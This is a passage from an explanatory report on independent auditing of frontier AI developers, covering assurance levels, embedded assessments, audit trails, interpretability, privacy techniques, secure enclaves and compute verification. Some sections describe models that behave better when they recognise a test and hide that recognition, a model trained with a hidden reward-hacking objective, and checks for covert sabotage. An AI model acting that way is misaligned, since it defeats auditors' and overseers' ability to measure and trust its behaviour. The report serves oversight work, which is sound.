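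| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of all models; training data; any process or decision | Monitor continuously and review major decisions as the company makes them | Deception that compromises the monitoring; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including physical sites, for several independent teams | Verify hardware and logs, and inspect without warning | Completely new methods of evasion |

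The levels measure how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 auditor could conclude with high confidence that the safeguards are very poor.

The proposal's example conclusions show what a customer would gain at each level. An AAL-1 auditor might report that it found no evidence, in three weeks, that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report that it reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rule on this occasion. An AAL-3 auditor could say that the company carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. An AAL-4 conclusion should hold even if the company tried hard to cheat, so it might be good enough to check an agreement between the United States and China.

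Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI. Assessors had already done a few audits at that level, so it doesn't depend on new methods. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might mean those whose models are within three months of the best. It makes sense to require more confidence in audits of these developers because the newest abilities are the least understood. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by early to mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require heavy investment but might be feasible in early 2027 and late 2027, respectively.

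The main technical obstacle to the higher levels is that an auditor has to know nothing important is missing. This is hard because one employee can carry model weights out of a building on a USB stick, and one changed setting can switch off a safeguard.

AAL-1 sets a low minimum standard. The auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, and the paper acknowledges that some other fields would not call such work an audit. It keeps the word because AAL-1 gives better evidence than self-assessment. That is true, but a company could advertise an AAL-1 result as an "independent audit", and few customers would look up the level. Reserving the word for AAL-2 and above would probably be clearer.

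The $1 million cost of AAL-2 is unlikely to deter frontier developers, since it is a small sum for them. They also have to give up staff time, show outsiders their trade secrets, and accept that the auditors may find something embarrassing.

### AVERI, the institute behind the proposal

Miles Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit, in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. It works on standards, tools and policies for auditing frontier developers. According to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought for 14 staff and two years of work. It plans some pilot audits but does not intend to run audits as a business, so it doesn't need to please developers as customers.

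Miles Brundage, AVERI's founder, lists its donors in *The Launch of AVERI* and says that none provides a majority of the money. They include the charitable funders Halcyon Futures and Coefficient Giving. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models. TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), adds that AVERI accepts free model credits from frontier developers but no cash.

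AVERI has accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives, and from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if insurers required audits. These ties look modest, and AVERI discloses them.

AVERI's staff also helped write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Evaluators who follow it disclose who they are, what they examined, what limits they faced on access and publication, and any conflicts of interest. Their pay must not depend on the result. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard", which seems right, because evaluators can follow it even if they had very little access, as long as they disclose that.

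### An audit from start to finish

Suppose the company whose language model runs the CV tool claims, "In 2026, neither customers nor staff could use a new model until it had passed our cyberattack tests." The steps below apply Brundage and colleagues' recommended process to this invented claim.

The auditor first establishes exactly what the claim means, such as whether "new model" includes a version adapted for one customer, or whether the researchers who built a model count as staff who use it. The contract then sets out the scope, and the final report has to list whatever the audit left out and why.

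The auditor next sets the criteria, before seeing any results. For example, the criteria may require that the company tested the exact version it released, with the safety filters off, and that a named person signed off the result. Auditors can draw criteria from laws, standards and the company's own policies, but no generally accepted and detailed set exists for frontier AI. This is a serious gap because an auditor who has only the company's policies to use will give a good report to any company that follows them, even if they are lax.

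The auditor and the company also agree on access. Auditors might work on the company's premises or on laptops it supplies, to protect its secrets. In return, the company should not watch the tests or train its models on the test questions. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

The auditor then repeats a sample of the company's cyberattack tests and checks that the tested model is the one in use. The auditor can also hide marked text among the test questions. If a later model reproduces that text, it has probably been trained on the questions. Results also depend on the test's set-up, since a model may fail a task in a plain chat but succeed once it has tools and many attempts. OpenAI therefore suggests that evaluation reports specify which claim a test's set-up was meant to support.

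Records and interviews show whether the company followed the rule. Suppose the company lists 200 releases, and staff started using five of them before the tests were complete. An auditor who checks 20 at random has a 59% chance of missing all five. Checking all 200 would catch them, unless the company had left them off the list. The auditor might then learn about them only from an engineer, who perhaps mentions an "experimental" version that half the office has used since March.

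The auditor drafts its findings, and the company can correct factual errors and supply evidence the auditor missed. The company should not be able to negotiate the conclusions, but the final record includes its objections. An arbitrator can settle disputes that the two sides cannot resolve themselves.

The board, senior executives and sometimes a regulator get the full report. The public gets a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

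Companies usually want time to repair faults before anyone publishes them. OpenAI included this among seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a security hole, which criminals could exploit. It is much less reasonable for a finding that staff used five models too early, because there is nothing left to repair and only the company gains from waiting.

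Finally, the auditor has to keep the conclusion up to date. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident as it happens, and monitoring fast-changing settings automatically. A finding should lapse when the facts it depends on change.

### What auditors need to see

An auditor with query-only, or "black-box", access can send a model inputs and read its outputs. "White-box" access also lets the auditor study the model's weights and internal activity, or train it further. "Grey-box" access falls in between. Access to the developer's documents and staff is separate, so an auditor could have full access to the weights without ever meeting an employee.

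*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument against relying on queries alone. An auditor who can only query a model learns how it responds to the questions they thought to ask, and cannot easily tell why it gave those answers. With access to the weights, the auditor can also search systematically for inputs that cause failures and train the model a little to bring out abilities it was not showing. Auditors can use documents and training data to decide where to look.

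Queries are enough to check some claims but not others. An assessor can check the CV tool's pass rates from inputs and outputs alone. But the claim that a model has no dangerous abilities covers everything the model could do, and no list of queries can test all of that. To check such a claim, auditors need at least a version without safeguards, because otherwise they can't tell whether the model is unable to help an attacker or its safeguards are preventing it from doing so.

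In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested how much an auditor's access matters. They trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training. Teams who knew that something was wrong with the model, but not what, then tried to identify the objective. The teams that could examine the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model did not.

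The result supports Casper and colleagues, but few teams took part. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more, and a company might agree to share only one. The experiment was also easier than a real audit in one important way, because every team knew there was something to find, while an auditor who finds nothing in a real model has to decide when to stop looking.

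Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. This fits the invented audit above, where an engineer could have mentioned what the sample missed. But what an employee says is harder for anyone else to check than a log.

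### When the model or the company knows it is under test

The Volkswagen software mentioned earlier cheated by detecting the conditions of an official emissions test and turning up the cars' pollution controls. On the road, they polluted far more. The laboratories' measurements were accurate, but they didn't reflect how the cars ran outside the laboratory. Researchers exposed the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

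An AI model may also behave better in tests than in real use, even if nobody at the company intended it. Test questions often look artificial, and a capable model can detect this. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 test tasks, an auditor would see about one failure instead of ten, and would estimate the failure rate at 0.1%. With 100,000 test tasks, the estimate would still be about 0.1%, and the auditor would be more confident in it.

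There is some evidence for a milder effect. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning, to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do so visibly, which makes the effect harder to detect. It could be a particular problem for auditors who work inside a developer's offices, because they may look like the developer's employees to the model.

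Chiodo proposes the equivalent of a road test, sampling what a model does in real use when it has not detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this doesn't help anyone anticipate a problem before it occurs. Both are right, so an auditor would want records of real use as well as tests, and would treat any disagreement between them as a finding. Access to a model's internals may also help, since they could show signs that the model has recognised a test even when its written reasoning contains none.

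A company can also behave differently while auditors are watching. It could show them only its most careful team, follow its release rule strictly for three months, or submit a safer model than the one its customers get. AAL-2 auditors would use statistical signatures to check that the audited and deployed models match. Surprise inspections begin only at AAL-4.

### What outside assessors did in 2026

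Most outside examination of frontier models is still testing. OpenAI says that before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, it gave outside laboratories early versions to test for deception, hacking and skills relevant to biological weapons. METR measured how long a task the model could complete on its own. Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom also test models before release, under voluntary agreements such as those described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Brundage and colleagues credit these institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

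Public trackers such as Gray Swan's, launched in December 2026, help buyers compare test results for different developers' models, but they can't show how a company makes decisions or what it runs internally.

A few assessments have gone further. METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage work, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. In November 2026, METR also reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development, which testing a finished product could hardly have revealed. That finding worried people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

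The closest thing to the January proposal is "embedded" assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed it on 12 September 2026 as a way to verify a slowdown in AI development, and promised evaluators the same access that Anthropic's own risk teams have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access", and the company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

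| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a test of its monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
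| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |

Transluce is unusually open about the limits of its assessment. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the assessment's staff, decides whether to grant more access, and can ask Transluce to redact confidential material. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can't publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use, but it will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish which requests OpenAI refused.

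Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish something an OpenAI employee said in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency". They are useful because a reader who knows what the assessor could not see is less likely to be misled, but they do not replace the missing evidence.

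Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has fallen short but welcomes the programme because OpenAI runs it voluntarily.

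Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the assessment's scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Its November announcement had promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models" and training checkpoints for the first stage. That sounds like more than one model, but the word "selected" let OpenAI choose which ones. Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

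Transluce's six-week pilot with a handful of models is roughly AAL-1, although Transluce will also see some safety-case documents, which belong to AAL-2. Apollo's four months are long enough for AAL-2, but an AAL-2 auditor also looks at company practices more broadly, and if Meinke is right, Apollo's scope would be much too narrow for that. All four pilots deal mainly with how models behave and whether the company would notice. None sets out to cover theft of model weights, criminal misuse or harm to users' mental health. By the standards of *Frontier AI Auditing*, nobody had announced a full AAL-2 audit of a frontier developer by early December 2026, several months after its authors had hoped one would be feasible.

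### Can auditors keep pace?

Models change faster than auditors can write reports. If a developer releases a new model every three months and an audit takes four, the report will describe a model that customers have already stopped using. This is a good reason to audit the organisation, whose practices change more slowly, and to automate tests that don't need people. It is also a reason to audit models during training, as Apollo and METR are trying to do.

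Finding enough qualified people may be harder. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, since nobody else can judge that part of the work. Developers compete for the same specialists and often pay more. In his interview with Kahn, Brundage proposes assembling "dream teams" from accounting firms, security testers, safety non-profits and universities. That could work for a few large audits, but it is less clear whether there would be enough specialists for many more.

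Embedding also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks and come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" (quoted in Krywko). The problem is hard to avoid because the people auditors most need to talk to are the ones they find awkward to criticise. Rotating auditors between companies would help, but they would leave just as they began to understand each company. Who pays the auditors also affects their independence.

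Demand for outside audits is about to rise sharply because leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Companies can easily sign contracts by then, but an AAL-2 audit that began that day would not finish until the following spring at the earliest. In January, Brundage had warned against auditors producing many low-quality audits to meet unrealistic deadlines.

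## Software and hardware evidence for developers' claims

Even an auditor working inside an AI company depends on the company for most of the evidence, because the company keeps the logs, runs the models and controls the chips. The other six mechanisms in the 2020 report would make this evidence harder to fake, easier to interpret or safer to share.

### Audit trails

An audit trail is a traceable log of the steps in building, testing and running a system. It supports claims about the past, such as "we tested version 4 before we released it". Aircraft carry flight recorders for a similar reason. Standards for safety-critical engineering, such as IEC 61508, which the nuclear industry uses, set out the trails a company must keep. For example, an assessor should be able to follow a safety requirement to the part of the design that meets it, and from there to the test that checked it. Brundage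 and colleagues proposed standards for AI too, and wanted them to be free to read.

An ordinary log is weak evidence because whoever keeps it can edit it. A hash chain makes edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one character gives a completely different code. In a hash chain, each entry includes the code of the entry before it. The example below uses invented four-character codes, while real ones often have 64 characters.

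| Entry | Content | Code of previous entry | Code of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: tested version 4, ratio 62% | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10 March: released version 4 | 7c1e | a940 |
| 3 | 2 April: raised the pass mark from 60 to 65 | a940 | 5bd2 |

Suppose the maker of the CV tool later changes 62% to 82%. The code of entry 1 becomes, say, e317, which doesn't match the 7c1e in entry 2. The maker can recalculate entries 2 and 3 to hide this, but the last code will then no longer be 5bd2. An employer who received 5bd2 by email on 2 April can show that somebody rewrote the log. If nobody outside the company holds a code, the maker can rewrite the whole log and nobody can detect it from the codes.

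A hash chain protects an entry only after someone has written it. If the maker tested version 4 ten times and logged only the best result, the log would be misleading even though the chain was intact. The automatic logging that the AI Act requires helps with this, though the Act doesn't require hash chains. A log that nobody can alter also conflicts with privacy if it contains CVs, because applicants may ask the employer to delete them. The maker can keep the CVs elsewhere and log only their codes, after adding random characters to each CV so that nobody can match a code to a CV by guessing its text.

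### Interpretability as audit evidence

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model works inside. Their findings could support a claim such as "the tool does not use applicants' gender". Pass rates alone can't show whether this is true, because men and women might pass at different rates for other reasons.

Brundage and colleagues gave two tests for an explanation: it should give the user enough insight, and it should be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model does. An explanation can easily pass the first test but fail the second. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the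 one. A user would have found that explanation clear, but it did not match what the researchers had traced.

An auditor of the CV tool could therefore start by training a simple classifier to guess applicants' gender from the tool's internal activity. If the guesses are 90% correct, the information is present, but the tool may not be using it. To find out, the auditor edits out the activity that carries the information and scores the 4,000 CVs again. If 300 decisions change, that is evidence against the maker's claim, though the auditor must check that the edit didn't remove something else, such as years of experience. If no decisions change, that supports the claim, but the tool may also store gender in a second way that the auditor missed.

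That last gap is the main weakness of interpretability as evidence. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For an auditor, finding a harmful mechanism is strong evidence that it exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists.

Sometimes an auditor doesn't need interpretability. In 2019 customers accused the Apple Card of giving women lower credit limits than men. New York's financial regulator statistically analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Interpretability matters more for rare or hidden behaviour, where there are too few cases for statistical analysis.

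### Federated learning and differential privacy

Privacy-preserving machine learning covers several methods for using data without exposing it. They support claims about who can learn what from the data, and each protects against a different threat.

Federated learning would let three employers train a shared CV tool without pooling their applicants' CVs. A central server sends each employer the current model. Each employer trains it on its own CVs and sends back only its changes to the model. If the employers have 1,000, 2,000 and 1,000 CVs, and their training changes one of the model's numbers by +0.2, +0.5 and −0.1, the server changes that number by the average weighted by CV count, +0.275, and begins the next round.

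Federated learning supports the claim "no CV left the employer", which an employer can check by monitoring what its computers send. It doesn't show that the finished model reveals nothing about the CVs, because models can memorise parts of their training data. It also makes bias harder to find, since nobody can examine all the data together.

Differential privacy deals with memorisation by adding noise. The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, which differ in one person's record. A procedure M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

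P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

Including your record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. If ε is small, people can learn little about you from the result.

Brundage and colleagues illustrate the idea with a survey in which people flip coins. The maker of the CV tool could use it to ask applicants about disability. Each applicant flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully, and if it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A disabled applicant then answers "yes" with probability 0.75, and anyone else with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

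If 300 of 1,000 applicants answer "yes", the maker can estimate that about 10% are disabled, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.25 plus half the true share. This estimate is less precise than if everyone had told the truth, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points instead of 2. One applicant's "yes" raises the probability that this person is disabled from 10% to 25%, so the applicant can still plausibly deny being disabled.

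With an ε of 8, the multiplier is nearly 3,000, and the same reader could in the worst case go from 10% to 99.7%. A developer that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε therefore promises almost no specific protection. A buyer also needs to know what counts as one record. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025, has an ε of 2 or less (with a very small allowance for failure), but the guarantee treats each passage of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, as one record. A fact about you that appears in 500 passages gets much less protection. Google also reported that the model performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

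An outside auditor can sometimes refute a stated ε. The auditor could give the developer 1,000 invented CVs, and the developer would train the model on a random half. If the auditor can then identify 60% of the CVs used, while wrongly flagging 10% of the others, the ratio is 6. An ε of 1 allows a ratio of at most 2.7, so a claim of ε = 1 would almost certainly be false. If the attack fails, the claim may be true, but a better attack might still refute it. To confirm the claim, the auditor has to check that the training code added the noise.

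### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets the maker calculate with data it can't read, so an employer can send an applicant's CV for scoring without revealing it to the maker. The previous two methods don't hide the CV.

In a toy version, the employer has a secret key, 7, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 1,000. To encrypt the number 2, it picks a random number, 123, and calculates 123 × 7 + 2 × 100 + 1, where the final 1 is a small random error. The result is 1,062, which has a remainder of 62, so the encrypted number is the pair (123, 62). To encrypt 3, it picks 45 and an error of −2, which gives (45, 613). The maker adds the pairs without knowing the key or seeing the original numbers, and gets (168, 675). The employer subtracts 168 × 7 from 675, takes the remainder, 499, and rounds it to 5 hundreds, which gives the sum, 5.

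Anyone could guess this key, but real systems use keys of a thousand numbers or more. Finding such a key from many slightly wrong equations is the "learning with errors" problem, or LWE. The errors grow with every calculation, so long calculations need repeated clean-up steps, which slow them down. To save time and space, many systems use a variant called Ring-LWE, which gives the numbers extra mathematical structure. Apple has used homomorphic encryption for a few simple lookups on iPhones since 2024, but running a large language model this way is still far too slow for ordinary use.

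If the set-up is sound, an employer has good reason to believe the claim "we cannot read your applicants' CVs". But homomorphic encryption doesn't by itself show that the maker ran version 4, or that it calculated the scores honestly. The maker can't see the scores either, so it can't monitor them for bias unless the employer cooperates.

### Do the lattice results of November 2026 matter here?

LWE belongs to a family of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by its AI, that attacks some versions of Ring-LWE and a related problem. Most discussion was about encryption standards for ordinary messages. The attack is no practical threat to these standards, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group of cryptographers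 Anthropic had briefed. Even for the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer.

The new algorithm may affect homomorphic encryption, though this is an inference, since CIRG's statement doesn't discuss it. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* (Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, 2024) recommended key sizes on the assumption that nobody knew how to exploit the extra structure of Ring-LWE. The new algorithm exploits that structure for the same kind of ring that many homomorphic systems use.

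The attack's advantage also grows with the ring's size, called its degree. The message standards keep the degree at 256 and get more security by combining more rings, whereas homomorphic systems commonly use degrees in the thousands, up to 32,768 and beyond. The attack's running time grows roughly like n^(log n) for degree n. Ignoring all constants, that is 2⁶⁴ for a degree of 256 and 2²²⁵ for 32,768, while an exponential attack would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2³²⁷⁶⁸. Larger rings therefore add much less protection against a quantum attacker than designers had assumed.

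The attack is impractical, though, because its constants are enormous. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the size of the errors and of the modulus (1,000 in the toy example) strongly affects whether an attack succeeds, and homomorphic systems use different values from the message standards. Someone would have to work out how much computation the attack needs for each system.

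In *Now It Can Be Told*, written just before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) concluded that Ring-LWE no longer counts as hard for quantum computers. An update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), added that the resources the attack needs grow exponentially with the rank, the number of combined rings. This should reassure users of the message standards more than users of homomorphic encryption, which often relies on a single large ring.

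Nobody needs to stop using homomorphic encryption today, but it's reasonable to be less confident that it will keep data secret in the long term. An attacker could copy encrypted data now and wait for better algorithms and a large quantum computer. This risk matters little for CVs but more for medical records. Designers can instead use plain LWE, which the new attack doesn't affect and which CIRG thinks Anthropic's other findings support. Plain LWE needs larger keys and makes calculations slower. Federated learning and differential privacy don't themselves depend on lattice problems.

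### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that runs a program in encrypted memory, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change it. With remote attestation, it can support the claim that an audit result belongs to the model you are using.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a system for this. Applied to the CV tool, it would work as follows:

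1. The enclave starts up, and the chip measures the software by calculating its hash.
2. The enclave creates a new encryption key. The chip signs the measurement and the public half of the key with a secret key that nobody can extract from the hardware.
3. The maker and the auditor verify the signature with the chip vendor's public key. They compare the measurement with the one they expect, which they can calculate because the enclave's software is public.
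4. If the two match, the maker sends its model in encrypted form and the auditor sends its test. Neither sees the other's material.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and the statement goes into a public log.
6. When an employer later uses the tool, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the audited one. Each score comes with a signed statement that links it to the audit.

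This solves two problems from earlier sections. The maker can't submit a careful model to the auditor and sell a different one, and it can't train on the test questions because it never sees them. If the maker installs version 5, the hash changes and the old result no longer applies. Apple already uses part of the method in its Private Cloud Compute service, where iPhones send requests only to servers that attest to running published software.

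For the prototype, Schnabl and colleagues compressed a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to fit into the enclave. They gave it 500 questions from each of three standard tests.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
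| Graphics chip, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

By the prices in the paper's table, running the prototype in an enclave cost about 48 times as much as using a graphics chip. A test of 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours, compared with about eight minutes on the graphics chip. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference comes from using an ordinary processor. The paper's summary puts the prototype at 21.7 times the cost of a graphics chip, but that figure fits the version without an enclave.

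Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on graphics chips with built-in enclaves, but they didn't test this. A frontier model also needs many chips at once, which the enclaves they considered did not support.

Compression is a problem for the evidence as well as the score. The system can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, so an audit of the compressed model may miss a fault in the full one.

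Everyone also has to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around enclaves' protections, some of which require physical access to the machine. Repeating an audit on several vendors' hardware would make the result more believable, but then a breach of any one enclave could leak the model. Running a flawed test in an enclave also doesn't correct its flaws. If the model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, the chip will still sign the misleading result.

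### Measuring computing power

A developer's computing power is hard to hide completely because it requires buildings, electricity and expensive chips. Measuring it can support claims such as "this is the only large model we trained this year".

There are two ways to estimate it. One starts from the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. If the model has 10¹² active parameters, meaning those it uses for each token, and the developer trained it on 2 × 10¹³ tokens, the total is

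6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

The other starts from the hardware. If 30,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer kept them 40% utilised for 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, the total is

30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10⁷ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

The figures agree, so the developer's account is consistent. If the developer had claimed only 5 × 10¹² tokens, the first method would give 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the hardware records would show four times as many. The unexplained 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be enough to train three more models of that size. The developer might have used more data than it admitted, trained something it didn't declare, or lost months to failed runs. The auditor couldn't tell which from the mismatch alone, but would know that the account was wrong or incomplete.

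This check finds only large discrepancies. If utilisation could have been anywhere from 30% to 50%, the hardware estimate ranges from 0.9 to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer could adapt a finished model for cyberattacks with 10²⁴ operations, less than 1% of the total, and an auditor would see nothing unusual.

Definitions also cause errors. Many chips do about twice as many operations a second at lower numerical precision, so an auditor who assumes the wrong precision will be off by about a factor of two. The factor of six also leaves out the computing a model uses to generate text while it learns by trial and feedback, which can be substantial.

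In 2020, Brundage and colleagues found no standard way to report computing power. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for developers of general-purpose models describe two methods for estimating it and accept an error of up to 30%. That is precise enough to decide whether a model exceeds a legal threshold, but not to detect a small hidden project.

The best evidence would come from someone other than the developer. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which have their own records of how many chips each developer used and for how long. When a developer owns its data centre, no cloud company has these records, although the developer's electricity bills may help.

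### Computing power for academics

Academics are useful checkers of developers' claims because they have no product to sell, but they often lack computing power. Brundage and colleagues argued that with more of it, academics could run large models, use AI to search for faults in other AI, build open alternatives to commercial systems, and repeat developers' work to see whether it took the resources reported.

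Several governments have provided computing power for researchers. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and models. The UK opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 AI chips, in 2025. The EU's Jupiter supercomputer, in Germany, has about 24,000.

Companies have far more computing power than academics, and xAI already had 100,000 chips in one data centre in 2024. If Isambard-AI did nothing else, and its chips performed like those in the example above, it would need about 21 months to repeat the training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and by then the model would be out of date. Academics can still do a great deal of testing with far less computing power, but however many chips they have, they need the developer to give them access to the model's weights.

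The NAIRR pilot also depends partly on contributions from companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues warned that such support may rise and fall with a company's fortunes. This arrangement also means that some researchers rely on gifts from the companies whose claims they might want to check.

### Proofs about training and outputs

An outsider can check a training run without repeating all of it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which declared training run had produced each fingerprint. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

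*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a developer might prove what data it used to train a model. The developer saves copies of the model during training and commits in advance to the data, its order and the random numbers used. A verifier then repeats the training between some of the saved copies and checks that the resulting model is nearly the same. The paper also describes a check that requires less computation. A model does unusually well for a short time on data it has just seen, so a saved copy that shows no such effect on the declared data is suspicious.

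Suppose the developer split the run into 1,000 stretches and used forbidden data in 50 of them. A verifier who repeats 60 stretches at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 50. This requires 6% of the original computation, which would take Isambard-AI 38 days in the example above. If the developer cheated in only one stretch, the chance falls to 6%. The verifier must also tolerate small differences, because chips don't always round numbers in the same way, and a developer could try to hide cheating within that tolerance. The verifier also needs access to the data and the saved models, which a developer would probably allow only on its own premises or in an enclave.

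Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove a statement mathematically without revealing the secrets behind it, and unlike enclaves, they don't require anyone to trust a chip vendor. For example, the CV tool's maker could publish a code that commits it to version 4, then prove that a particular score came from that version without disclosing the model.

The obstacle is the time needed to generate a proof. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, though the proof was tiny and quick to check. Training is much harder to prove. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images, for a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and the model in the compute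 example is 100,000 times larger. Proving times will probably keep falling, but in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still described proofs of this kind as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. For now, they suit small models, or a few disputed decisions by a larger one.

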